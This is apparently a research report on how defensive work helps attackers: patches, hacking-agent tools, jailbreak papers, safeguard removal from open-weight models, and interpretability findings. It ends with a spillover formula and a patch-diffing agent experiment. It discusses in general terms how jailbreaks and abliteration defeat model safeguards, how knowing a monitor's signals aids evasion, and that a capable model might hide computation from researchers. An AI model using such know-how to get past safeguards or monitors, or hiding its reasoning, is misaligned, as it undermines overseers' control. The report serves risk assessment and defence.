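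The researchers borrowed their approach from software security. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that they worked confidentially for 10 months and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fix. This avoided most of the patch gap, because only the organisations that screen orders had to install the update, and they could do so before the public knew about the weakness. A vendor whose customers install their own updates rarely has that option.

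The team still had to decide what to publish, as do researchers who study the weaknesses of AI models' own safeguards. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to hold more back. The team published the paper but put the sensitive data and code under tiered access, with tiers based on how dangerous the material could be, from low-risk summaries to working software. Anyone who wants the restricted material has to apply to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

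Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and the researchers gave it an endowment to keep the system running. *Science* accepted these terms, and Horvitz believes it is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for this kind of hazard.

Restricting the data makes particular sense for a detector. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, also restricts access to its data, which record how each screening tool classified each sequence. Publishing them would give an attacker the results of a great many tests without the need to run any. The paper itself reveals much less, though it does disclose that the weakness existed.

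The follow-up gave the four updated tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers concluded that the updated tools work against widely used protein-design software, but that better design software could eventually defeat them. They want future screening to predict what a sequence does instead of relying on its resemblance to known threats, but no such system is ready for use. Meanwhile, placing an order is a poor way to test a detector in private, because the company can investigate the sequence and the customer.

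### The case for sharing tools anyway

Many defenders object to withholding security tools. Baloo objects to programmes that limit who can use AI models with strong hacking skills, and the argument applies equally to tools built on those models. Baloo accepts that restrictions can slow the spread of attack skills and gain time. But small firms and public bodies often can't make up for a missing tool with staff and money, as a large company can. Defenders also need to understand how an attack works to judge how serious it is. Baloo says the export controls on encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders.

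Baloo's employer is a security company with an interest in the outcome, but the FBI's advice supports part of the argument. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) recommends that organisations run automated tests on their own networks. It explains that occasional tests by people measure only how well a network resists attacks at human speed. An organisation that can't afford a commercial product will have trouble following this advice without free tools.

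Defenders also argue that capable attackers will build their own tools anyway. Withers reports that China has dozens of initiatives to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws. But even capable attackers used the free tools in 2026. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the use of ARTEX in an attack on the IT company ConnectWise to Chinese state-backed hackers. Palo Alto Networks thinks, with moderate confidence, that the Cairn campaign gathered intelligence for China. Its operators had added their own components to the public version of the tool. Free tools probably saved these groups some work, but the gain is likely larger for people who couldn't have built anything similar. The FBI says ARTEX lets attackers with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Withholding a tool would hinder these less skilled attackers most.

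Equal access also doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Withers points out that defenders have to protect all their systems, while an attacker can choose a few to test. If the best AI tools are expensive to run, an attacker may be able to afford them when a defender can't. The tools of 2026 cost tens of dollars per company, which most defenders can afford too. But a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it, and organisations were slow to install patches even before these tools spread.

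Withdrawing a tool after release seems to achieve little. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on October 8, 2026, but copies remained available elsewhere. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet at some point between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and the publicity may have attracted new users of every kind, so the count doesn't measure criminal use.

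A late withdrawal can hurt defenders more than attackers. The security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies, some of which remained available. ThreatBook warned users to question whether such copies were safe. A careful hospital administrator would probably stop using the tool, while a criminal could run a copy on a rented server at much less risk.

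## Published AI safety research

Attackers can run a testing tool as soon as they download it, but they usually have to do more work to turn a safety paper's findings into an attack. How much more depends on whether the researchers publish a general idea, working code, or something in between.

### What attackers can take from a paper

Much of this research is about *jailbreaks*, inputs that get an AI model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Some papers reveal only that a certain kind of jailbreak works. For example, *Moral Combat* (2026) reports that moral-sounding requests can hide a harmful purpose from a language model. A reader with bad intentions would still have to write and test such requests, but would know that they were likely to work.

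Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A new insight mostly helps fairly capable attackers, while code helps less capable ones and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

A list of measured weaknesses saves attackers the work of comparing targets. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) ran an automated jailbreak against nine language models, with 25 test conversations for each. By their software's count, it succeeded twice against Qwen 3.5 35B and 21 times against Ministral 3 14B. An attacker could use these results to choose a model and get the attack from the researchers' published code. The ranking is rough because 25 conversations is a small sample. Developers can make such a list out of date by updating their models, but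 anyone can download these nine, and an update doesn't change the copies people already have.

Some lists published in defensive research take almost no skill to misuse. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured which websites 10 AI search services cite most. They then posted articles about a concept they had made up, and eight of the services cited the articles within seven days. Someone who wanted to spread a false claim would need little more than the list and an account on one of the websites.

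Publishing an agent's source code with a paper removes much of the work left for an attacker. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that present AI agents for hacking computer systems. Of these, 21 released their source code, and another six printed the prompts used for attacks. An attacker would still need a target and a model to run the agent on.

Researchers also publish datasets of harmful requests, which they use to test whether models refuse. The requests alone usually reveal little, because most criminals already know what they want to ask. They are more useful to someone developing a jailbreak, who needs varied requests to test it on. A dataset that includes correct answers can be much more dangerous, since it may contain the information that the safeguard is supposed to withhold. In biology, even a question can reveal hazardous information. The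 *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends publishing one example question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of the virus.

A description of how a safeguard makes decisions can help anyone who uses the protected system to get around the safeguard. If a bank announced that it reviews every transfer above $10,000, fraudsters would send $9,900. They wouldn't need to see the bank's software or test it repeatedly, as they might to evade a detector. Publishing such a description does more harm when the safeguard relies more on secrecy. A bank that also reviewed a random sample of smaller transfers could publish its rule with less risk.

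### Findings about the inside of a model

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Researchers hope it will reveal dangers that they can't find by testing a model's answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its techniques as inherently dual-use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November. For example, a paper may identify the part of a model that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Someone with access to the model could then look for requests that don't activate that part. Similarly, if attackers know which internal signals a monitor watches, they can look for inputs that don't produce them. Methods for correcting a fact that a model has learned can also insert a false one.

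Attackers need expertise to use published interpretability findings, and they usually need the model's weights, because companies that host models don't show customers the models' internal activity. Open weights remove the second obstacle and make the first less important, because one skilled person can alter a model and share it with people who have no expertise. People have used published research on how models refuse requests to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face associated with removing safeguards, about two-thirds of them compressed copies of altered models. The count doesn't separate models altered with the help of interpretability research from the rest, so it doesn't show how much that research contributed.

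Interpretability findings are often incomplete, which can be a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may have backup pathways that an analysis misses. A defender who wants to rule out deception has to find all of them, while an attacker may need only one way past a safeguard. The survey also considers whether AI models themselves might exploit published methods. A sufficiently capable model might learn to hide information from researchers, for example by spreading a computation across many components.

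Even so, Barez and colleagues don't think dual use justifies restricting interpretability research. They argue that better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. In one case they describe, researchers in 2023 proposed an explanation of how neural networks had learned a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and in 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete. These corrections would have been much less likely if the first team had kept its work private.

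But an account of how a network does algebra is of little use to an attacker, so the case supports openness only where the spillover is close to zero. The historical argument doesn't settle the question either, because attack and defence can both improve while one improves much more than the other. The survey's practical advice is more cautious than its general position. It recommends that researchers weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, hold some of them back, and work with developers to fix a deployed model's failures before publishing. This would leave most of the field open, but researchers would have to judge for themselves which findings are too dangerous to publish.

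### Safety research that makes models more capable

Safety research that makes models more capable in general also helps attackers, but this help counts as part of the model's abilities rather than as a defensive spillover. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Barez and colleagues list safety-oriented versions of this method among the standard safety measures, but the method also makes models better at following instructions.

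One way to recognise this kind of research is to ask whether it would still help an attacker if nobody had built the safeguard in question. A paper on evading a particular filter would not, but a better training method would help just as much.

Other developers can also apply such a method, once published, to their own models, including downloadable ones, which gives attackers better substitutes. An assessor deciding whether to withhold a model should then assume that attackers can do more without it and that withholding it is less effective.

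### GPT-2 and Grover

The AI community argued about these issues publicly in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it worried people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that this allowed time to analyse risks and benefits between releases. In August, OpenAI said malicious use of the version then available could still change its plans. It released the largest version in November.

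Meanwhile, several other researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two master's students at Brown University published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily reproduce the model too, and that withholding the original was therefore futile.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Survey respondents had rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest version's 6.72, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little risk. But the lack of observed misuse was limited evidence about the largest version, because OpenAI had not yet made it public. OpenAI also released a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's text, and acknowledged that adversaries could use the detector to evade detection.

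Researchers at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that could both write fake news articles and detect them. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, team member Rowan Zellers argued that models like Grover were still too weak and hard to control to do significant damage, and that a serious adversary could train its own, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train. Zellers also argued that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build defences. Grover was good at detecting fake articles because it was good at writing them, and it could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy.

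In practice, the two policies were fairly similar. The Grover team published its code and smaller models, but at first gave the largest only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. Zellers called this vetting far from ideal and wanted community rules that would discourage people from releasing attacks before defences existed. Oren Etzioni, who led an institute that had also staged Grover's release, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", as MIT Technology Review reported.

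When the Grover team used their detector to filter out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe give this result as a reason not to make the detector freely available.

Supporters of openness often compared AI with computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, justified releasing his team's language model by arguing that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against them, as security researchers do. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that this comparison is weak where no easy fix exists. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Burglars could use the method as soon as they read about it, but the only completely effective defence was for building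 owners around the world to replace their master-key systems, changing locks one at a time.

When a jailbreak is published, the developer of a hosted model can change the model for every user at once, which is even easier than distributing a software patch. But the change may not remove the weakness completely, and *Moral Combat* points out that stricter filters risk refusing more innocent requests. If the model's weights are open, even a perfect fix would not reach the copies that attackers already have.

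### Do attackers already know?

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 give much the same reasons for publishing as the Grover team did. Liu and colleagues argue that the threat already exists and that their measurements will help defenders more than manipulators, and they say they will withhold the tools that would make misuse easier.

Publishing a finding gives attackers nothing only if everyone who might misuse it already knows it in an equally usable form. Liu and colleagues tested whether the threat existed by paying a marketing firm $14. The firm put 13 posts about an invented research topic on five websites, and within an hour the AI search service Doubao had cited one. The researchers had found that AI search services often cited four of those five websites, so the firm probably knew some of what the paper would reveal. But one purchase from one firm doesn't show how many other people knew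 as much.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes a broader check, made for a study that released models without safeguards. Altered versions of nine of its ten original models were already public. The study didn't test the existing versions of four of those nine, and argues only that comparable models were available, not that they were equally effective. It found no public altered version of the tenth model but released its own anyway. People who want it must log in and share their contact details, but approval is automatic.

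*ADVERSA* (2026) relies on a weaker form of the argument. Its author didn't notify the companies whose models the study had jailbroken, because the general strategies were already in the research literature. But attackers may not have read that literature, and some may learn of the strategies from a new paper. Computer Weekly reports that Google's findings from early 2025 included a "handful" of cases in which attackers had tried publicly known jailbreak prompts, although those prompts may not have come from research papers. The small number is also out of date, since by May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a shift towards industrial-scale use of AI by attackers.

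Researchers sometimes argue that another team would soon publish the same finding. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could make it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Do defenders need the paper?

Publication helps defenders only if it tells them something new that they can act on and achieves more than a private warning would. *Moral Combat* argues that transparency motivates developers to build better safeguards. Lempinen and colleagues argue that if researchers stopped publishing testing tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. Neither ethics statement estimates the effect. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) is more explicit about its assumptions. It concludes in its ethics statement that the benefits outweigh the risks "under reasonable assumptions about defensive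 uptake by the community", but doesn't specify how much uptake that requires.

Researchers could measure uptake by recording how many developers fix a weakness after a private warning, and how many more do so after publication. Existing reports include only some of this data. Liu and colleagues warned all 10 search services, and six replied that they would consider the findings when improving their products, which is not a commitment to fix the weakness. Happe and Cito found that nine of the 54 hacking papers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's developer. Developers could still learn about the bypasses from the papers, but attackers could read them at the same time.

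Outside scrutiny is another possible benefit, but it may be scarce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and only one person assessed the papers.

Keeping safety research secret also has drawbacks. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes limited anecdotal evidence that AI companies leave some safety research unpublished, partly because of concerns about public relations. If a company doesn't explain why it is withholding research, outsiders can't tell whether the research is dangerous or embarrassing.

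### Does leaving out the details work?

Withholding details protects people only if attackers can't easily work them out, and researchers disagree about which details to withhold. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends keeping exact prompts, reusable templates and automation code private but letting authorised auditors see them under controlled conditions. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) provides a database of prompt templates so that others can reproduce its results. The team told four AI developers about the weaknesses before submitting the paper. *ContextualJailbreak* shares its full database of successful templates only with the affected developers, but acknowledges that adversaries could still adapt the high-level ideas.

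*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that published attacks could be rebuilt from the text of papers alone, although the original code still helped. Withholding code therefore probably slows attackers, but the delay is likely to shrink as AI models get better at implementing attacks from written descriptions.

### Weighing the risks

Many ethics statements assert that the benefits of publishing exceed the risks without estimating either. *Incalmo* (2025), which presents a system for automated attacks on networks, states this as a belief and points out that earlier dual-use security tools often helped defenders more than attackers. Happe and Cito found that 57% of the 54 papers they reviewed recognised that attackers could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. Four papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. Only two noted that better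 AI models would make their own system easier to abuse.

The audit covers hacking agents, so the figures may not apply to other safety research. Some authors may also have weighed the risks without writing about them. USENIX Security, a leading conference, now requires authors to include an analysis of the risks. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms without doing anything to prevent them.

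Navaie proposes a stricter procedure for decisions to withhold research. A committee would have to state who could misuse the material, how they could do it, how much harm is plausible, and whether that harm can be reduced. It would also have to decide how widely to share the material and when to reconsider. Researchers could answer the same questions before deciding to publish, since wrongly publishing is harder to reverse than wrongly withholding.

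## What decides how much attackers gain, and how to measure it

Patches, testing tools and safety papers help attackers by very different amounts. Shevlane and Dafoe list conditions that explain much of the difference. They wrote the list for AI research papers, but it also applies to patches and tools.

### What attackers need

*Counterfactual possession* is the chance that an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it or by getting it from other attackers. If criminals are already selling an exploit for a flaw, the patch reveals little that other attackers couldn't buy.

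*Absorption capacity* is an actor's ability to understand and apply knowledge it receives. What attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they notice and understand it, but also on what it contains. Shevlane and Dafoe use *sufficiency* to mean how much of what an attack requires is in the publication. A working exploit supplies nearly everything, while a one-line change to a program leaves most of the work to the attacker. Absorption capacity also includes transferability, since attackers have to convert defensive knowledge into an attack.

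More skilled attackers are more likely to be able to use a publication, but also more likely to know its contents already. Moderately skilled attackers, those in the "Goldilocks zone", therefore gain the most. Depending on the knowledge published, this zone can widen to include highly skilled attackers, if only a few of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, or beginners, if a published exploit takes almost no expertise to run.

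Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. A state agency may be able to do the research itself, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power.

### What defenders need

Like attackers, defenders gain only from knowledge that they lacked and can apply. Their gain also depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. The owner of a website can fix it once for every visitor, but some solutions require many people to act. Corsi and colleagues point out that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending against every attack.

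Sometimes no good solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which is very difficult to vaccinate against. Research into how to make such a virus could help attackers a lot and defenders very little.

### A rough formula

The *spillover coefficient*, s, is the attacker capability created per unit of defensive capability. A value of 0 means that attackers gain nothing, and 1 means that they gain as much as defenders do. Shevlane and Dafoe put no numbers on their list, but the attackers' side of it suggests a rough product:

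s = transferability × share of attackers able to use the knowledge × probability that those attackers lacked it

Transferability here means what the knowledge is worth to an attacker who can use it and didn't already have it, as a fraction of what defenders gain. Sufficiency enters the formula through the share of attackers able to use the knowledge, not as a separate term, because a more complete publication raises that share.

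Suppose a security company publishes a description of how its new detector works. An attacker who can use the description and didn't already know its contents gains 80% as much capability as defenders do. Half of all attackers can use it, and 40% of those didn't already know its contents. Then s = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, so attackers gain 16 units of capability for every 100 that defenders gain.

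The 40% has to refer only to attackers who can use the description. Suppose 50 of 100 attackers can use it, and 20 of those 50 lacked the knowledge. The other 50 can't use it, and all lacked the knowledge. Across the whole group, 70% lacked it, and putting 0.7 into the formula would give 0.28 instead of 0.16. That is too high because 50 of the 70 attackers who lacked the knowledge can't use the description.

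The defenders' gain affects s through transferability. If defenders gained half as much from the same description while attackers gained as much as before, transferability would double to 1.6 and s to 0.32. Both can therefore exceed 1. If defenders gain almost nothing, as with research into making an untreatable virus, s becomes too large to be useful, and an assessor should estimate the attackers' gain directly.

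The formula also leaves out how often each attacker attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that separately estimate the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the chance of success at each step, and the harm. If a published tool lets the same attackers attack ten times as often, the share of attackers able to use it won't reflect the increase.

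### How AI changes the numbers

AI lets a larger share of attackers use defensive knowledge, because a model can do work that used to require a specialist. In Anthropic's study of patched flaws, for example, the company's strongest model turned Windows patches into exploits for about $2,000 each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) adds that help with planning could increase both the number of people capable of an attack and the number of attempts they make each year.

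*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, helps explain how cost affects the size of this group. It assumes that each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. After a leading developer shows that a capability is possible, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and shared know-how usually make it cheaper for others to copy, so more actors find it worth acquiring.

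The same reasoning applies to building exploits from patches. Suppose 10 criminal groups each expect to make more than $100,000 from an exploit for a particular flaw, and 1,000 groups expect to make more than $1,000. If the exploit costs $100,000 to build, only 10 groups have a reason to build it, but if the cost falls to $1,000, 1,000 groups do. The first 10 would have built it at either price, so the lower cost mainly adds attackers with less to spend or less to gain.

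Sytsma concludes that measures that raise the cost, such as export controls, delay attackers only for a limited time. Defenders can use that time to control the other things an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm. These may stay scarce after the models are widely available. For example, a criminal with an exploit might also need a way to reach the target's network and a way to collect the money.

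AI may also make it less likely that attackers lacked the knowledge, because attackers can use AI to find flaws before any patch appears. Older studies suggest that two people seldom found the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated that 12.7% of the flaws in their data had more than one discoverer. CyberScoop reports that in a separate RAND study of secret zero-days, outsiders had found about 5.7% of a stockpile after a year.

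By 2026, however, the Linux kernel's security list was receiving duplicate reports every day, which had "never happened before", according to the maintainer Willy Tarreau (quoted in Willison, 2026). Another maintainer, Greg KH, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. The kernel's rules on *Security bugs* now require people who find a flaw with AI to treat it as public. The duplicate reports don't show how many attackers knew about these flaws, but attackers can use similar models and have no reason to report what they find.

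*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily cheap models could find flaws already discovered by an AI system from Aisle, a security company. The researchers work for Aisle and chose 95 of the system's published discoveries. They gave ten cheap models the files containing each flaw, but no description of it and no fix. The best model found 65 of the 95 over four attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, found 62. Three cheap models together found 70 for $66.

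Knowing which files to read is a big advantage in a large project, so an attacker without that knowledge would probably find fewer flaws. The models also reported between three and four supposed flaws for every one they rediscovered, which someone would have to sort through. The type of software mattered a lot. The best model found all 24 flaws in JavaScript code, but the median model found only 31% of those in C, which is used to write much basic internet software.

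Flaws found by stronger models may be much harder to rediscover. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws connected with Claude Mythos Preview, again telling them which file to examine. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and newer models may do better. Still, if attackers' models can't find such flaws, a patch for one reveals more to them than a patch for a flaw any cheap model could find.

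AI's overall effect on s therefore depends on which change is larger. This table keeps transferability at 0.8 and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of attackers able to use it | Probability that they lacked it | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

If AI raises the share of attackers able to use the knowledge from 0.5 to 0.8, s drops below its starting value only if the probability that they lacked the knowledge falls below 0.25. A lower s is not necessarily good for defenders, because it may mean that attackers already know about the flaw. Keeping the patch secret would then protect few people, and delaying it would leave everyone exposed for longer.

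### Attacking with and without the patch

The inputs to the formula are hard to observe separately, but researchers can measure some of their combined effect. They choose an attack task with a clear test of success and give the attacker everything a real one would normally have. They then run the task with and without the patch, tool or paper they are studying, keeping the time and budget the same. The difference in success shows how much that material helped the attacker.

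*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends judging AI models the same way, by the advantage they give a determined user over documents, search engines and software that are already available. The baseline matters because an experiment that withholds a public description of a flaw, when real attackers would have it, will overstate how much the patch helps them.

Researchers can also run such experiments with people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes human uplift trials, which are based on randomised trials in medicine. These trials need separate groups because a person who has already broken into a system can't attempt it again as a beginner. An AI agent can start again with no memory of its last attempt, so researchers can compare the same agent's attempts at the same tasks.

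*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this with patches. They built 100 tasks from real flaws in 53 open-source projects. Each task gave an agent the unpatched and patched versions of a program as binaries, with no source code or description of the flaw. To recover a flaw, the agent had to produce an input that made the unpatched version fail but not the patched one. To exploit the program, it had to break into a running copy of the unpatched version and read a secret file. They checked each successful run by hand to rule out cheating, such as taking the secret directly from the test environment. They also turned off the models' safeguards for the main experiments.

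| Agent | Flaws recovered (of 100) | Programs exploited (of 100) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 |

Codex averaged about two hours per task. All three agents recovered far more flaws than they could exploit, much as Anthropic's models did with Windows.

These results all come from agents that had the patch. To find out what the patch added, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with only the old program, and compared the results with runs that also included the patched one. With the patch, Codex recovered 18 flaws instead of 11, and exploited 5 programs (25%) instead of 2 (10%).

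The patch also cut the average cost per task from $36.59 to $31.42. Dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives about $366 per exploit without the patch and $126 with it. In Sytsma's terms, the patch lowers the cost of the capability and so makes it worthwhile for more attackers.

The patched program showed Codex where the fix was and let it check whether an input affected only the old version. In one task, Codex compared the two versions and saw that the fix recalculated a memory address after the program had moved some data. It worked out that the old version was still writing to the previous address, and used this to build an exploit. Without the patched version, Codex kept exploring the program broadly and never reached the flaw.

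Codex read the records of all 26 successful exploits in the main test, 20 of its own and six by Claude Code, and classified how the patch had contributed to each. In 17, the patch had led directly to the exploited flaw. In seven more, it had influenced the search in some other way. For example, Codex sometimes decided that the patched flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for a better one. Because these classifications are Codex's own, they are weaker evidence than the comparison of runs with and without the patch.

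The 15-point difference already accounts for what Codex could discover alone, because the 10% baseline includes those discoveries. Multiplying the difference by the probability that attackers lacked the knowledge would count independent discovery twice. An assessor would still have to account for attackers who could buy an exploit or get one from someone else.

### Why 20 tasks are not enough

With 20 tasks, each success changes the rate by five percentage points, and the difference in exploitation is three tasks. If the patch made no difference and Codex's results just varied from run to run, a gain of at least three tasks would still happen between 13% and 23% of the time, depending on how many tasks Codex exploited in only one of the two conditions. The evidence that the patch helps with recovering flaws is much stronger, because a gain of at least seven tasks would happen by luck only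 about 1% to 3% of the time.

Results vary considerably between runs. When Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks, it exploited an average of 11.7% of them per run, but 25% in at least one run.

The usual way of calculating error bars can hide how uncertain such small samples are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually makes the error bars far too narrow for small ones. For two successes in 20, it gives a 95% range from −3% to 23%, although a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson method, which suits small samples better, gives 3% to 30% without the patch and 11% to 47% with it.

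A standard calculation suggests that an experiment with about 100 tasks in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25%. The benchmark has 100 tasks. Running Codex on all of them without the patch would cost about $3,700, based on the average cost in the smaller test.

Even a precise measurement of the difference would soon be out of date, because the difference changes as models improve. A model gains nothing from a patch if it is too weak to exploit anything, or strong enough to find and exploit every flaw alone. The patch helps most between these extremes, where a model may succeed only with it. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same argument about people.

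The result also depends on how well the target is protected. In the main test, Codex exploited 20 programs. When the researchers rebuilt those programs with standard protections against memory attacks, Codex exploited only two. Some of that drop may be due to run-to-run variation and technical failures, but the patch would probably add less than 15 points against well-protected software.

### From a test result to s

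The experiment measures how much a patch helps an attacker, but s also requires the defenders' gain in the same units. One simple option is to count each flaw removed and each exploit gained as one unit. The 20 patches removed 20 flaws and gave Codex three more exploits, so s is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15. This is close to the formula's 0.16 only by coincidence, since the inputs to that example were invented.

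The estimate assumes that every attacker has an agent as good as Codex but without safeguards. If only half of them do and the rest gain nothing, s falls to 0.075. If the patches also reach only half of the vulnerable systems, defenders gain 10 units instead of 20, and s returns to 0.15.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) shows how much the definition of a defensive success can matter. It pitted AI agents against each other in contests where each side attacked and defended computer systems. Attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, about half as often as defenders patched a flaw (54.3%). But when a successful defense also required keeping the system running, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%, and attackers succeeded 1.2 times as often as defenders. When it required preventing every intrusion, the defenders' rate fell to 15.2%, and attackers succeeded 1.9 times as often. These ratios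 compare overall success rates and are not values of s, but an estimate of s would also depend on how defensive success is defined.

Attackers' and defenders' gains might both be measured in money. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on finding, exploiting and patching the same 40 flaws, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. One agent found 12.5% of the flaws, worth $3,720 in rewards, and patched 90%, worth $14,152. However, the reward a company pays for a report may be far less than the damage an attack would do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) instead compares attacking and defending agents by what they achieve for a given budget. This puts both sides' costs in dollars, but an assessor still has to decide how many blocked attacks offset one successful attack.

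Many more flaws can also be exploited in a test than are exploited in real attacks. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. Some attacks go unnoticed and others may come later, so the true figure could be higher. But an assessor who treated every possible exploit as an attack would greatly overestimate the harm.

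Release decisions could provide some of the data needed for a better estimate. Commey calls for records of who received a model, how long defenders took to put a fix in place, and what substitutes were available. To measure spillovers, the records would also need to cover attacks that used a published fix, and whether the attackers already knew about the flaw. Investigators can often tell which flaw an attacker used, but not how the attacker learned of it.

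The share of attackers able to use a patch is especially hard to measure because researchers can't recruit a representative sample of criminals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says a truly representative group is probably impossible even for its own kind of study, and recommends recording participants' characteristics to learn how the benefit varies between people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds that researchers often disclose little about how they carry out current misuse tests, and proposes describing possible attackers in more detail.

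Until better data exist, assessors can work with ranges. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a method in which assessors ask experts to estimate each input, turn the answers into probability distributions and run many simulations to see how the uncertainty combines. Suppose experts thought that transferability was between 0.6 and 1, that between 30% and 70% of attackers could use the knowledge, and that between 20% and 60% of those attackers lacked it. Then s would be between about 0.04 and 0.42. Most simulations would give values well inside that range, but the experts' ranges could still be wrong.

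## Adding the spillover to a welfare model of release

Commey's model has no term for s yet, so an estimate of s can't affect a release decision based on it. The model scores each of the four release policies by its *welfare*, which is its benefits minus its harms, added up over time, with later years counting for less. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the model works and did not estimate them from data, so the scores can show which considerations favour which policy, but a developer can't use them to decide what to do with a real AI model.

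### How long each side waits

When a developer withholds a model, attackers and defenders have to wait for a substitute. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers get one at a yearly rate of λ_S and defenders at a rate of λ_D. A group's chance of getting one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In the paper's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. Attackers have a 61% chance of getting a substitute within a year, and defenders have a 50% chance.

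The model also needs a discount rate, ρ, which sets how much less the future counts than the present. The baseline rate of 0.35 a year is steep. Harm a year from now counts 70% as much as harm today, and harm in two years counts half as much. The waiting rate and the discount rate combine into one number:

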